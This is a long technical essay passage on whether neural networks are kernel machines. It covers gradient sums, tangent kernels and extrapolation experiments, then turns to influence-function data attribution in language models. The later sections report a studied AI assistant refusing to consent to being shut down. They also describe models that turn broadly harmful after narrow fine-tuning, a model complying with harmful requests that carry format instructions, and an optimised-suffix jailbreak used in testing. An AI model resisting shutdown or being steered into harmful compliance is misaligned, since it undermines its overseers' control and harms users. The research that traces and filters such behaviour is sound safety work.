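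This concession matters because any function can be written as a kernel sum if the coefficients may depend on the query. Suppose a pocket calculator squares numbers, and two unrelated stored examples have similarities of 0.5 and 0.2 to the query 5. With coefficients of 25 and 62.5, each example contributes 12.5, and the total is 25. Suitable coefficients exist for every other query too, but we learn nothing from them about how the calculator works. Domingos's coefficients do carry information, but it comes from the training run whose loss derivatives they average, not from the form of the sum.

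Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine*, looked for conditions under which a network is a kernel machine in the strict sense. They considered classifiers with labels y of +1 and −1 and used the loss of a support vector machine, C · max(0, 1 − y f(x; w)), where C is a constant. To this they added half the squared length of the last layer's weights as a penalty. Under gradient flow, the output on a query then changes at the rate

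df(x; w)/dt = −f(x; w) + C Σᵢ yᵢ K(x, xᵢ; w)

where the sum runs over the examples whose margin, yᵢ f(xᵢ; w), is still below 1. The first term comes from the penalty and makes the initial model's output fade exponentially. After five units of training time, less than 1% of it remains. If the tangent kernel K also stays fixed, training converges to

f(x) = C Σᵢ yᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

with the sum again over the examples whose margin is below 1. This is an ordinary support vector machine. Its coefficients are the same for every query, and the initial model has dropped out.

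The kernel stays fixed only in the limit of infinite width. For a network with layers of m neurons and a penalty of strength λ, Chen and colleagues proved that the output differs from the kernel machine's by at most a constant times ln m/(λ√m). Widening the layers from 1,000 to 100,000 neurons shrinks this bound only about sixfold.

For networks of ordinary width, they proposed moving the size of the loss derivative into the kernel:

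∫ |ℓ′ᵢ(t)| K(x, xᵢ; w(t)) dt

If the loss derivative never changes sign, as in classification, only that sign remains in the coefficient. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence* objects that the new function, like Domingos's loss-weighted path kernel, is not symmetric. It can still reproduce the network's outputs, but it is no longer an inner product in a feature space, so the theory of kernel machines doesn't apply to it.

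### Moving the error into the kernel

*An Exact Kernel Equivalence* offers its own repair, an exact sum in which each training step is a separate kernel machine. A run of 10,000 steps therefore gives 10,000 machines. The paper proves that they merge into one if each example's loss derivative is the same at every step.

A useful training run can satisfy this condition even though errors shrink as a network learns. The paper does this by taking the log-probabilities of the classes as the network's output. The cross-entropy loss is then minus the log-probability of the right class, so its derivative is −1 for that class and 0 for every other class, however well the network has learned the example.

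The shrinking error is now part of the kernel. As in the earlier comparison of log-odds with probabilities, the choice of output only changes how the loss gradient splits into a loss derivative and an output gradient. With two classes and log-probabilities as the output, the example's output gradient includes the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability of the right class. That factor therefore also scales the example's similarity to every query. The paper's appendix notes that the reduction fails if the conversion of scores into log-probabilities is counted as part of the loss. It also has no reduction for squared error, where the loss derivative changes whenever the output does.

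The result is a kernel machine by the paper's definition, but it reverses the usual procedure. With a support vector machine, the builder chooses the kernel and training then finds the coefficients. In the reduction, the coefficients are known before training and are equal in size for all examples, while the kernel depends on the whole training run. Everything the network learns is therefore in the kernel, its measure of similarity. The repair supports the claim that networks are kernel machines but undermines the claim that their features are predefined.

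The initial model must also give the same output for every input, because b has to be a constant. Setting the last layer's weights to zero, as the paper does, ensures this. With ten classes, every log-probability then starts at log 0.1, or about −2.3. If the initial outputs vary, the sum with a constant b is only approximate. A pretrained language model gives different outputs for different queries, so a fine-tuning run can't meet this condition.

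### How much the kernel changes during training

The claim about predefined features is most accurate for infinitely wide networks. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, explain that the weights of such a network change little during training if they are suitably initialised and the learning rate is low. The gradients therefore hardly change, and the features are the gradients at the random starting weights. These depend on the architecture and on chance but not on the data. However, Fort and colleagues cite earlier work in which infinitely wide networks did better than their fixed kernels once the learning rate was high enough.

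Fort and colleagues studied networks of ordinary size by training image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They trained each network normally up to a chosen point, replaced it with its linear approximation at that point, and continued training the approximation. This freezes the tangent kernel partway through training. By varying the point, they measured how much accuracy the network gained from letting the kernel change for longer.

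The kernel changed rapidly at first. After three or four passes through the data, it outperformed the starting kernel by a factor of three. It then kept changing at a steady rate, but freezing it hurt performance less and less. A kernel frozen after 15% to 45% of the training time did as well as the fully trained network. A kernel machine with fixed features could therefore replace the rest of training, but the network had learned those features from the data.

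The rapid early phase also makes the kernel hard to predict. Fort and colleagues copied a partly trained network and trained the copies further on different random batches. Copies made after the first two or three passes through the data ended up in the same region, with low loss all along the straight line between them. Copies made earlier could end up in different regions, so the order of the first few thousand examples may affect which kernel a network develops.

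Guo and colleagues took ten images from each class of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and computed the cosine similarity between the output gradients of every pair. Before training, the similarities did not clearly separate the classes. After training, images of the same class had high similarities, while images of different classes had similarities near zero.

The same change appeared in a simpler task, where a network learned to tell points on a circle from points inside a slightly smaller disc. Points near the edge of the disc have close neighbours of both classes. In gradient space, most of a point's 100 nearest neighbours came to share its label. The similarity between the centre of the disc and a point halfway to the circle rose to nearly 1, while the centre's similarity to points on or outside the circle fell towards zero and sometimes became negative. This happened with four different optimisers,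 including plain stochastic gradient descent and Adam.

Another of their experiments separates the effect of the labels from that of the architecture. They trained two networks with the same two-layer architecture, one to reproduce a sine wave and the other a square wave, which jumps between −1 and 1. Neighbouring inputs had similar gradients in the sine-wave network, but in the square-wave network they could be far apart in gradient space if they were on opposite sides of a jump. Kernels that depended only on the architecture and the random starting weights would not differ in this way.

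Some tasks are easy enough that the gradients don't have to come from a trained network. Calder's model for telling the digits 1 and 7 apart used gradients from a network with random weights and was as accurate as the trained network.

### In what sense the features are predefined

Domingos can accept all these measurements. He described the features as gradients of a predefined function and wrote that gradient descent only selects which of these features the kernel uses. However much the kernel changes, it remains the inner product of two gradients, and the architecture determines the formula for those gradients.

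But the gradients include the learned representation. In the earlier two-step example, f(x) = u(v₁x₁ + v₂x₂), the derivative with respect to u is v₁x₁ + v₂x₂, the model's single hidden number. Its formula stays fixed, but its value for the input (0, 1) rises from 0 to 0.198 because training changes v₂. In any network with a linear last layer, the entries of the output gradient for that layer are the embedding, which is what researchers usually mean by a learned representation. A network that predicts from its gradients is therefore also using its learned representation, so Domingos's contrast between the two does not hold.

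His claim is true in the broad sense that training can only produce functions the architecture allows. This applies to every learning method, including those he recommends as better at discovering representations. In the narrower sense, features are predefined if someone could compute them without the training data. Ordinary kernel machines usually have such features, as do infinitely wide networks in the limit described above, but the networks that Fort and colleagues and Guo and colleagues trained did not.

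*An Exact Kernel Equivalence* proves a stronger version of Domingos's result, but its interpretation is closer to the view he rejects. In its experiments, most contributions to a prediction reflected an overall change in the network's internal representation. The paper suggests that a network mainly uses a wide range of data to learn a transformation of its inputs, after which only a trivial calculation remains.

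The gradient sum also can't be evidence for or against memorisation. Henighan and colleagues' toy network represented individual data points when trained on few examples and general features when trained on many, and the sum has the same form in both cases.

### Learning to fill in shapes

Even a kernel machine in the strictest sense can predict correctly far from its training data. Suppose we train f(x) = wx, starting from w = 0, on a single example with input 1 and label 2. The weight rises to 2, and the model outputs 2,000 for the input 1,000. Its kernel is the product of the query and the training input, and its one coefficient is the same for every query. If the true rule is doubling, the output is correct even though 1,000 is far from the training input. A kernel that shrinks towards zero with distance would have failed here, but a network's kernel doesn't have to shrink this way.

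Courtois and colleagues tested whether networks could learn a harder rule by giving them the outline of a shape to fill in. The task goes back to Minsky and Papert's debate about perceptrons in the late 1960s. It has a simple solution: a pixel is inside the shape if the number of outline pixels to its left in the same row is odd, and outside if the number is even. The rule needs some refinement where the outline runs along a row. A network with enough layers can apply this rule, so the experiment tests whether gradient descent finds it.

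They first trained a U-Net, a widely used image network that processes its input at several scales, on 10,000 computer-generated shapes. The average overlap between the predicted and true shapes, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover together, was 99.80%. The network also correctly filled in some unseen shapes that were tricky enough to confuse a person. But on one even more complicated shape, the overlap was only 51%. If the network had learned the exact rule, the added complexity would not have reduced the overlap.

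Courtois and colleagues take this failure as support for Domingos. It shows that a network can get near-perfect test results without having learned a general rule. It is weaker evidence about kernels, because Courtois and colleagues could not compute the tangent kernel for a network of this size, and they trained it with an optimiser that their version of the theorem doesn't cover. The failure would also be expected if the network had learned an imperfect rule.

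They then used single rows of 128 zeros and ones as inputs. For every position, the network had to output whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. There are more than 10¹⁴ such strings with exactly ten ones, but the training set had 10,000 examples, so the network could not succeed by storing the answers.

They designed a network for this task by hand. For two digits u and v, the expression

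max(0, u − v) + max(0, v − u)

is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Since max(0, ·) is the ReLU activation, a small piece of network can compute this for a pair of digits. Applying it to neighbouring pairs, then to pairs of the results, and so on, gives the answer for all 128 positions after seven rounds. Two channels (numbers stored per position) are enough to represent the exact solution. Whether training found it depended on the details:

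| Version of the network | Result of training |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 8 channels | Never found the exact rule, unless it started very close to the solution |
| 8 or more channels | Found the exact rule. After training on strings with 10 ones, the error on strings with 20 ones was about 10⁻⁷ |
| One convolution covering more positions | Never found the exact rule |
| Additional convolutions | Found an approximate rule. After training on strings with 10 ones, the error was about 10⁻⁴ for 4 ones, 10⁻³ for 10 and 10⁻² for 20 |

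The network with 8 or more channels is a counterexample to the claim that gradient descent can only interpolate between training examples. It learned from strings with 10 ones and was almost perfect on 100,000 strings with 20 ones. Courtois and colleagues still conclude that a network only learns from similarity and that nothing guarantees perfect extrapolation. A small change to the architecture was enough to prevent success, which supports their conclusion about guarantees. But their experiments don't support the claim about similarity, unless "similarity" includes whatever allowed this network to apply the exact rule.

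The version with additional convolutions made smaller errors on strings with 4 ones, which it had never seen, than on new strings with 10 ones, the kind it had trained on. Its errors tracked how difficult the input was rather than how far it was from the training data.

These results partly support Domingos. He wrote that the architecture builds knowledge of the target function into the kernel, and Courtois and colleagues had designed the successful network's architecture around the answer. Much of what made extrapolation possible in this experiment came from that design.

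### What the sum can predict

We can write a sum over training examples for both the network that learned the exact rule and the U-Net that didn't, so we can't use the existence of the sum to predict which network will succeed. Comparing optimisers shows this more directly. In Courtois and colleagues' earlier task with two ones per row, plain gradient descent found a rule that worked for every possible input. With more than two ones, it failed outside the training set, and switching to Adam solved the problem. Guo and colleagues' formula for expected outputs covers Adam too, so the output is a sum over training examples under both optimisers, although only Adam led to a rule that carried over to new inputs when rows had more than two ones.

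If the kernel is fixed and known in advance, one can use the sum to calculate the outcome of training without running it. Chen and colleagues used their equivalence to derive limits on a very wide network's error on new data, and on how much an input can change before the predicted class might change too. If the kernel changes during training, one has to train the network to find it, and by then the network's output is already available.

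A weaker kind of prediction is possible even with a changing kernel. Training can't correct an error if no training gradient points in a direction that would reduce it. Guo and colleagues proved a related theorem for squared loss. As the learning rate approaches zero, the errors that remain once training has settled approach the null space of the kernel, which is the set of error patterns that produce no update when multiplied by the kernel.

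In the earlier linear model with two conflicting examples, for instance, both errors are still large at the best compromise, but the resulting updates cancel out.

Guo and colleagues present the theorem as an account of generalisation error, the error on new inputs. But their proof averages the training loss over the whole distribution of inputs, as if the network had unlimited data. The theorem therefore covers errors that no amount of data would remove. It does not explain why a network that fits a limited training set does well or badly on other inputs, which was the question in the shape experiments.

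Their small worked example is more relevant to that question. A ReLU network with six hidden neurons learned the line y = 2x + 1 from inputs between 0 and 1.98. Each neuron responded only to inputs above its threshold. When all six thresholds started at 1, every neuron took part in training, and the test error fell steadily. When one threshold started at 2, that neuron never responded to a training example, so it never changed. But it still added its arbitrary initial output to predictions for test inputs above 2, and the test error stayed higher.

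One can detect this problem without knowing the right answers, by counting how many independent directions the gradients of the training inputs span and then counting again with the gradients of the test inputs added. An increase, which Guo and colleagues call a rank gap, means that some test inputs depend on directions in weight space that the training gradients do not span. The check is less useful for large networks, because when a network has far more weights than training examples, nearly every new input adds a direction, even if the network handles that input correctly.

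The similarity between training and test gradients may be a better guide. Guo and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits and tested it on printed ones. It did poorly on 6, 7 and 9 and relatively well on the other seven digits. It tended to be more accurate on digits whose printed and handwritten versions had more similar gradients. They also found that a network trained on the digits 0 to 4 didn't separate 5 to 9 into clusters in gradient space, and that letters had low similarity to all the digits. They conclude from these results that networks mainly memorise and interpolate. But a network that has only learned to recognise digits has no correct answer to give for the letter M, and there is no reason to expect a network to separate 5s from 9s if it was never trained to tell them apart. The printed digits are the fairest of these tests, and the network partly succeeded on them.

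### Proofs of open theorems

In 2026, AI systems proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. Their training data could not have contained those proofs. This rules out the strongest reading of "memorise and match", that a network can only return or blend answers it has already seen.

A language model can write a new proof without contradicting the gradient sum. It writes the proof one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the log-probability of each token is the initial model's value plus contributions from training examples. Each token then becomes part of the input for the next prediction. Thousands of these predictions can produce a text that, as a whole, resembles no training document, even if every step resembles something in the training data. Many systems also generate several attempts and use a proof checker to select the correct ones, and the sum doesn't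 describe this selection.

A defender of Domingos could therefore say that the model matched each step of the proof to similar steps in its training data. To test this claim, one would have to fix the measure of similarity before seeing the proof. If the measure is the trained network's own kernel, two steps count as similar whenever training on one would have helped with the other. Any success then counts as matching, so no success could refute the claim.

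### Training on a model's own attempts

Reinforcement learning makes it less clear what the stored examples are. In a common form of it, a language model writes several attempts at a problem, a checker gives each a reward, and training makes the better attempts more likely. A basic update is

change in weights = ε Σⱼ Aⱼ ∇ log p(attempt j; w)

where p is the probability that the model assigns to the whole attempt and Aⱼ is its reward minus the average reward. Suppose one of four attempts at a proof is correct and receives a reward of 1, while the others receive 0. The average is 0.25, so A is 0.75 for the correct attempt and −0.25 for each of the others.

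This update is again a sum of gradients, with −Aⱼ in place of the loss derivative, so the output on a later query is still the initial model's output plus a sum of contributions. But the terms now belong to texts that the model wrote itself during training, so a successful argument it has "memorised" may be one that no person ever wrote. The checker also adds information about which attempts were correct, which was in neither the initial model nor the problem.

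Generative adversarial networks are a more extreme case. In these, a generator turns random numbers into images, while a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish these images from real photographs. Guo and colleagues derived the generator's sum under the assumption that the discriminator is as good as possible at every step. The terms in this sum belong to the random inputs that the generator received during training, and none belongs to a photograph. The photographs affect the generator only through the discriminator, which determines the direction of each correction. Matching a query against stored examples would here mean comparing new random numbers with old ones.

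For a language model, one could assign the contributions to individual attempts or total them for each problem. One could also try to trace each attempt back to the earlier training texts that made the model likely to write it. The gradient sum doesn't do this, because it takes the attempts as given. Removing an early attempt would change the weights, which would change all the later attempts. *RL-IF* addresses the same difficulty for simulated robots.

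The initial model still limits what this kind of training can achieve. If every attempt at a problem fails, all the rewards equal the average and the update is zero. But training can combine skills that the initial model rarely uses together. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the initial model has a 10% chance of getting each one right, so its chance of producing the whole solution is one in ten billion. If training on shorter problems raises the chance for each step to 90%, the chance for the whole solution rises to about 35%. Most of that increase comes from the model's own successful attempts at the shorter problems, none of which contains the full solution.

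## What the method shows about large models, and to whom

Even a correct sum over training examples explains little if it takes too much compute to calculate or if nobody can make sense of its million terms, and both problems arise with large language models.

### What a full sum costs

A model might have a billion weights, a million training examples and ten saved checkpoints. Each gradient then has a billion entries, and each entry takes four bytes at standard precision.

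| | Amount |
|---|---|
| One gradient | 4 gigabytes |
| Gradients of all the examples at one checkpoint | 4 petabytes |
| Gradients of all the examples at ten checkpoints | 40 petabytes |
| Training gradients to compute | 10 million |

Computing ten million gradients takes about as much work as training on the whole dataset ten times, which the model's developer can probably manage. Storing them is harder, because the space required grows with the number of examples times the number of weights, as *GraSS* (2025) points out.

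One can avoid storing the training gradients by first computing the query's ten gradients, which take up only 40 gigabytes. One then computes each training gradient, takes its inner product with the query's, and discards it. But the next query requires computing another ten million gradients. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) reduced this computation by processing dozens of queries together, which works only if the queries are ready at the start.

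Ten checkpoints also give only an approximation. If plain gradient descent used each example once, in batches of 100, the step-by-step sum would need only one training gradient per example, or one million in all, but it would also need the weights from all 10,000 steps (40 terabytes) and 10,000 gradients for every query. Jeffares and colleagues compute gradients for every training and test example at every step, which they expect to be impractical for very large networks.

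### Making gradients smaller

Random projection multiplies each gradient by a fixed random matrix, reducing it from a billion numbers to, say, 10,000. On average this preserves inner products. The typical error in a cosine is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of entries kept, or 0.01 here. Each gradient now takes 40 kilobytes, and the whole collection takes 400 gigabytes instead of 40 petabytes. After projection, a cosine of 0.3 is still easy to detect, but one of 0.005 can't be distinguished from noise. Projection therefore preserves the top of a ranking better than the many small terms below it. Keeping more numbers improves the estimates, but *LoRIF* notes that the gradients then need more storage and take longer to read.

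A random matrix for a billion weights would be enormous. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) never build the full gradient. For a single token, the gradient of a linear layer is the product of an input vector and an error vector. They project each vector to 32 numbers, so the layer's gradient becomes a 32 × 32 table with 1,024 entries. They then replace the table with the product of two vectors of 32 numbers each, leaving 64 numbers to store.

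This last step is a low-rank approximation. It works well if most of a text's gradient lies along one direction, but the table sums the effects of all the text's tokens, and those effects may differ. If a table has two perpendicular parts with strengths 3 and 2, the approximation keeps only the first, which accounts for 69% of the squared length. If a document teaches two unrelated things, the approximation may therefore keep a trace of only one.

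Reddy and colleagues also used gradients from only the last four blocks of the transformer (a stack of similar blocks). The gradient calculation runs backwards from the output, so it can stop after those four. To choose the number of blocks, they tested how well gradient similarity to the training data predicted which mathematics problems a model would newly solve after training. Their measure, the AUC, is the probability that a random newly solved problem scores higher than a random problem that was not newly solved, so 0.5 is chance. Two blocks gave 0.65 and four gave 0.684, while six or eight added little. With these shortcuts and a model of 0.6 billion weights, they processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight high-end graphics processors.

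A sum that leaves out some layers also misses whatever the examples changed in those layers. In the three-parameter example, the last-layer sum missed most of B's effect. Grosse and colleagues found that influence in language models was spread about evenly over the layers on average, and that the middle layers reflected the more abstract connections.

Researchers disagree about which layers to keep. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) recommends the first layer, which turns words into vectors. It argues that in later layers, the gradients of different examples largely cancel, so a large gradient there overstates an example's effect. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (Vitel and Chhabra, 2025) tested this by adding noise to the training data of eight language tasks, removing the 30% of examples that ranked worst and retraining. The amount of cancellation in a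 layer did not reliably predict how useful its gradients were, and the middle attention layers worked best. Ranking the examples in each layer and combining the ranks often worked better than averaging the scores.

Newer work reduces storage and computing time further. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) presents a method that stores less than 16 kilobytes per example and remains competitive with compression methods that store over 100 times as much. It covers models with up to 32 billion weights. The paper tested how closely the compressed scores reproduced the ranking from uncompressed influence functions, so any errors in that original ranking remain. *dattri-LLM* (2026), a software library, saves time without changing the scores. For each layer, it either builds the gradient or keeps it as separate factors, whichever takes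 less computation. On average, it runs 3.2 times as fast as the fastest earlier libraries.

### How many examples carry a prediction

Even a perfect sum is hard to use if its terms are spread over the whole training set. Suppose that ten examples each contribute 0.05 to an output, 520,000 contribute 0.0001 each, and 480,000 contribute −0.0001 each:

| Group | Total contribution |
|---|---|
| Ten largest | 0.5 |
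| Small positive terms | 52 |
| Small negative terms | −48 |
| Whole sum | 4.5 |

The ten largest terms together make up only 11% of the total, even though each is 500 times as large as an ordinary term. The rest comes from a slight imbalance among a million examples, none of which is worth listing individually.

The absolute values of the positive and negative terms in this example add up to 100.5, about 22 times the net result. The linear model with two conflicting labels had about the same ratio after ten units of training. When so much cancels, "share of the prediction" is an unreliable measure, since the small positive terms alone add up to more than eleven times the net result.

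Measurements for large language models seem to be scarce, and the best-known ones are of estimated influence, not contributions. For a model with 22 billion weights, Grosse and colleagues found that the most influential 1% of the sequences they searched accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Influence is highly concentrated in that sense, but in a search of five million sequences, 1% is still 50,000 texts.

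They call this a very crude measure because it ignores all the negative values. If many small influences are essentially random and cancel out, counting only the positive ones makes the small influences look more important than they are. The real concentration may therefore be higher, and the researchers knew of no good way to correct for this.

An influence of 1 means that adding another copy of a text would multiply the probability of the model's whole answer by about 2.7. Grosse and colleagues plotted influences for eight queries to their largest model, which has 52 billion weights. No text had an influence as large as 1, and values above 0.1 were rare. For the query "Inflation is often measured using", the text they show has an influence of 0.055, so another copy would raise the probability of "the Consumer Price Index" by about 6%. They concluded that the model had learned these answers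 from many texts together, not from a handful it had memorised.

### What tracing found in pretrained models

Grosse and colleagues compared language models with between 810 million and 52 billion weights, and were the first to apply influence functions to models of this size. They estimated the inverse Hessian with an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately.

In one query, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the top training texts shared phrases with the answer, such as "continue existing", but were about subjects like church history. For the largest model, the top text was a scene from a science-fiction novel in which the computer Hal seems lonely and wants the crew to stay. Another top text described a man trying to survive in a desert. Larger models also showed more abstract connections for programming, mathematics and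 questions in other languages.

The connections could be surprisingly sensitive to word order. A training text had a substantial influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the answer. When Grosse and colleagues reversed the order, the influence fell almost to zero.

The researchers did not simply show the highest-scoring texts. They marked texts as spurious if almost all of their influence came from a few tokens, because these texts often looked irrelevant, but they could not tell whether such scores were errors or real effects. They also searched only part of the training data and left out the attention layers. They studied pretrained models smaller than the assistant that had given the answers, so the results describe how a model could become able to give a response, not why the finished assistant gave it.

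For the 810-million-weight model, the texts EK-FAC ranked highest clearly shared words with the query, while those ranked highest by plain inner products of gradients had no noticeable connection to it. A raw gradient ranking may therefore be of little use to a reader, even when its terms correctly describe what a training step would do.

### Harmful answers after narrow fine-tuning

More recent studies mostly trace behaviours rather than single answers. Many concern emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

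Reddy and colleagues took two models with this problem and compared the gradients of their harmful answers with those of 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 of secure code. The gradients of the insecure examples tended to be more similar to those of the harmful answers, with an AUC of 0.604 for a Qwen model and 0.865 for a Mistral model. This suggests a connection that isn't visible in the text, since code and harmful advice have little in common. But the models had trained on the insecure code and not on the secure code, which could also affect the gradients. The experiment also did not remove any data.

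Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, removed training data and retrained the model. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They asked it 44 questions ten times each, had another model score the answers, and combined the gradients of the answers into one query. They weighted each answer's gradient by the difference between its score and the average for its question, so misaligned and aligned answers had opposite signs. This removes much of what all the answers have in common, such as being in English.

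About 45% of the model's answers were misaligned. They retrained it with 12 different seeds for each version of the data:

| Data removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None, or a random 20% | about 45% |
| 20% with the highest estimated influence | about 40% |
| 20% with the lowest estimated influence | almost 55% |

The ranking is informative, but removing the worst-ranked fifth of the examples left most of the misalignment in place. Even the examples with low influence were harmful, and training on a selected 5% of the data produced misaligned answers 20% to 60% of the time, depending on the selection. Removing the examples that a text classifier rated most harmful made no significant difference, so the classifier was less useful here than the ranking.

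Paulo and colleagues could not determine why some examples were more influential than others. Overconfident and clearly wrong advice tended to score higher, but choosing examples by these properties worked less well than using the influence scores. Different models also ranked the examples differently, so an audit of one model may be a poor guide to another. For two of the three datasets, the correlation between two models' scores was sometimes negative, compared with 0.75 to 0.85 between different seeds of the same model.

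Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) also changed the query in *Concept Influence*. They took a direction in activation space that represents a trait such as "evil" and asked which training examples would increase the model's activation along it. For a violent answer about revenge that also mentioned privacy and speech laws, ordinary influence functions pointed to groups of texts about legal terms and tax relief, while the new query pointed to texts about criminality and conspiracy theories. Across four datasets that were half harmful and half benign, filtering with the new query changed the trait more than filtering with ordinary influence functions.

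A much faster method scores each text without gradients, using the activation it produces along the trait's direction. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds, compared with 1,161 for influence functions, excluding the time to estimate the Hessian. At that rate, a million examples would take 16 hours instead of 13 days. But the faster method sometimes failed when the fine-tuning data had little to do with the trait, as with incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems. Gradients were more reliable in those cases.

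### Harmful behaviour from ordinary training data

In these experiments, researchers added the harmful data on purpose. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* investigated a problem that arose by accident in OLMo 2 7B. Its developers had trained it on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely. The model then complied with harmful requests it had previously refused, as long as the request also contained an instruction about format, such as a word limit.

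The researchers ranked the 378,000 pairs by comparing activations. The top pairs were often harmful requests where the preferred answer complied and the other refused, so the labels appeared to be the wrong way round. Removing the top 30,000 pairs and retraining cut the harmful behaviour by 63%. Swapping their labels instead cut it by 78%, with a small loss in mathematics performance. The top pairs therefore included real mislabelled data. A gradient method did less well overall, although it did better than the activation method when they removed the fewest pairs. The gradient method took 128 processor-hours and the activation method took 12.

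Reddy and colleagues applied their gradient method to Tulu 3, a widely used fine-tuning dataset. They removed the 20% of examples whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers, then fine-tuned three small models on the rest. They tested the models with an attack that adds an optimised string of text to a harmful request:

| Model | Attack success, all data | After filtering by a language model | After filtering by gradients |
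|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The models mostly kept their other abilities. The gradients came from a separate Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights, so here a ranking from one model did help with others. The task may be easier than the one Paulo and colleagues studied, since it only requires finding a broad fifth of a varied dataset, not ranking thousands of similar pieces of bad advice.

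The removed examples included many arithmetic word problems and many examples with Python error messages. Reddy and colleagues suggest that very direct answers might teach a model to comply immediately, but they stress that they have not shown this. Someone reading the removed examples would probably not have guessed that they had anything to do with safety.

### Behaviours that filtering did not remove

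Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, report much weaker results. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 25,000 examples and studied seven habits that became more common, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each habit, they ranked the examples with several methods, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained. Except for refusing harmful requests, this generally reduced the habit no more than removing examples at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with words like "feelings", yet removing 10% of the data did not make the phrase less common. Deleting all the bold formatting from the training texts did not reduce the share of answers with bold text.

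They also fine-tuned the model only on coding problems, and all the habits except refusal became more common. Their best explanation is that the model learned to act like an assistant in earlier training, and that fine-tuning on almost any conversations makes it do so more. If so, most of the behaviour in the gradient sum comes from the initial model, and the rest comes from thousands of interchangeable examples. The sum could then be entirely correct even if no small group of examples could be removed to eliminate the habits.

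To check that their methods worked at all, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Each method then removed half of the data:

| Method | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Comparison of activation changes | 4,058 | 6.1% |
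| Classifier trained on activations | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model reading each text | 5,837 | 0% |

The influence functions barely beat random removal, and with 800 answers per test, the difference could be due to chance. A language model could solve this task by reading the examples, because the bad advice was easy to recognise. Reading did not help in the Tulu 3 experiment, where the examples looked harmless. So it makes sense to read the data first, and to use gradients when that doesn't work.

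### Choosing data and detecting unfamiliar inputs

A ranking can also help researchers choose which training examples to keep. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a public collection of conversations, which raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67 but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. They then trained it on only the 5% of the data that their least compute-intensive activation method rated safest. This method uses no gradients, and it gave the best result, with the model still scoring 67 for instructions but only 0.8 for evil.

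Bell proposed using training gradients to detect inputs unlike the training data, since training has no effect on the output for an input whose output gradient is perpendicular to every training gradient. The method collects the training gradients, finds the main directions in which they vary, and measures how much of a new input's gradient lies along those directions. It doesn't need a label for the new input.

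The test compared how a network trained on handwritten digits handled digits and pictures of clothing. Bell presents the result as a proof of concept and does not compare the method with established detectors on standard benchmarks. He argues that several successful detectors implicitly use part of the same information, for example by keeping only the strongest activations. That could explain why they work, but it doesn't show that using the full set of gradients would work better.

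### Whether examples help people

All these retraining experiments measured how data affects a model. A successful filter doesn't show that a list of examples helps a person understand the model. Paulo and colleagues could use their ranking to change the model's behaviour without being able to explain why it worked.

Grosse and colleagues had crowdworkers summarise the most influential texts for several queries. Such summaries can reveal a common theme, but people can easily find one in almost any list. Kowal and colleagues warn that people who read the top examples may disagree, miss patterns or see what they expected. They suggest automatically grouping the examples by the features each one activates in a language model, so that readers can compare whole groups instead of a few striking texts.

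A direct test would be to ask people to predict a model's answers to new questions, with and without seeing the training examples. Another group would need to see random examples on the same subject, because any relevant text might help people guess the right answer. The most informative questions would be those the model gets wrong, because someone who had learned only about the subject would predict the correct answer rather than the model's mistake.
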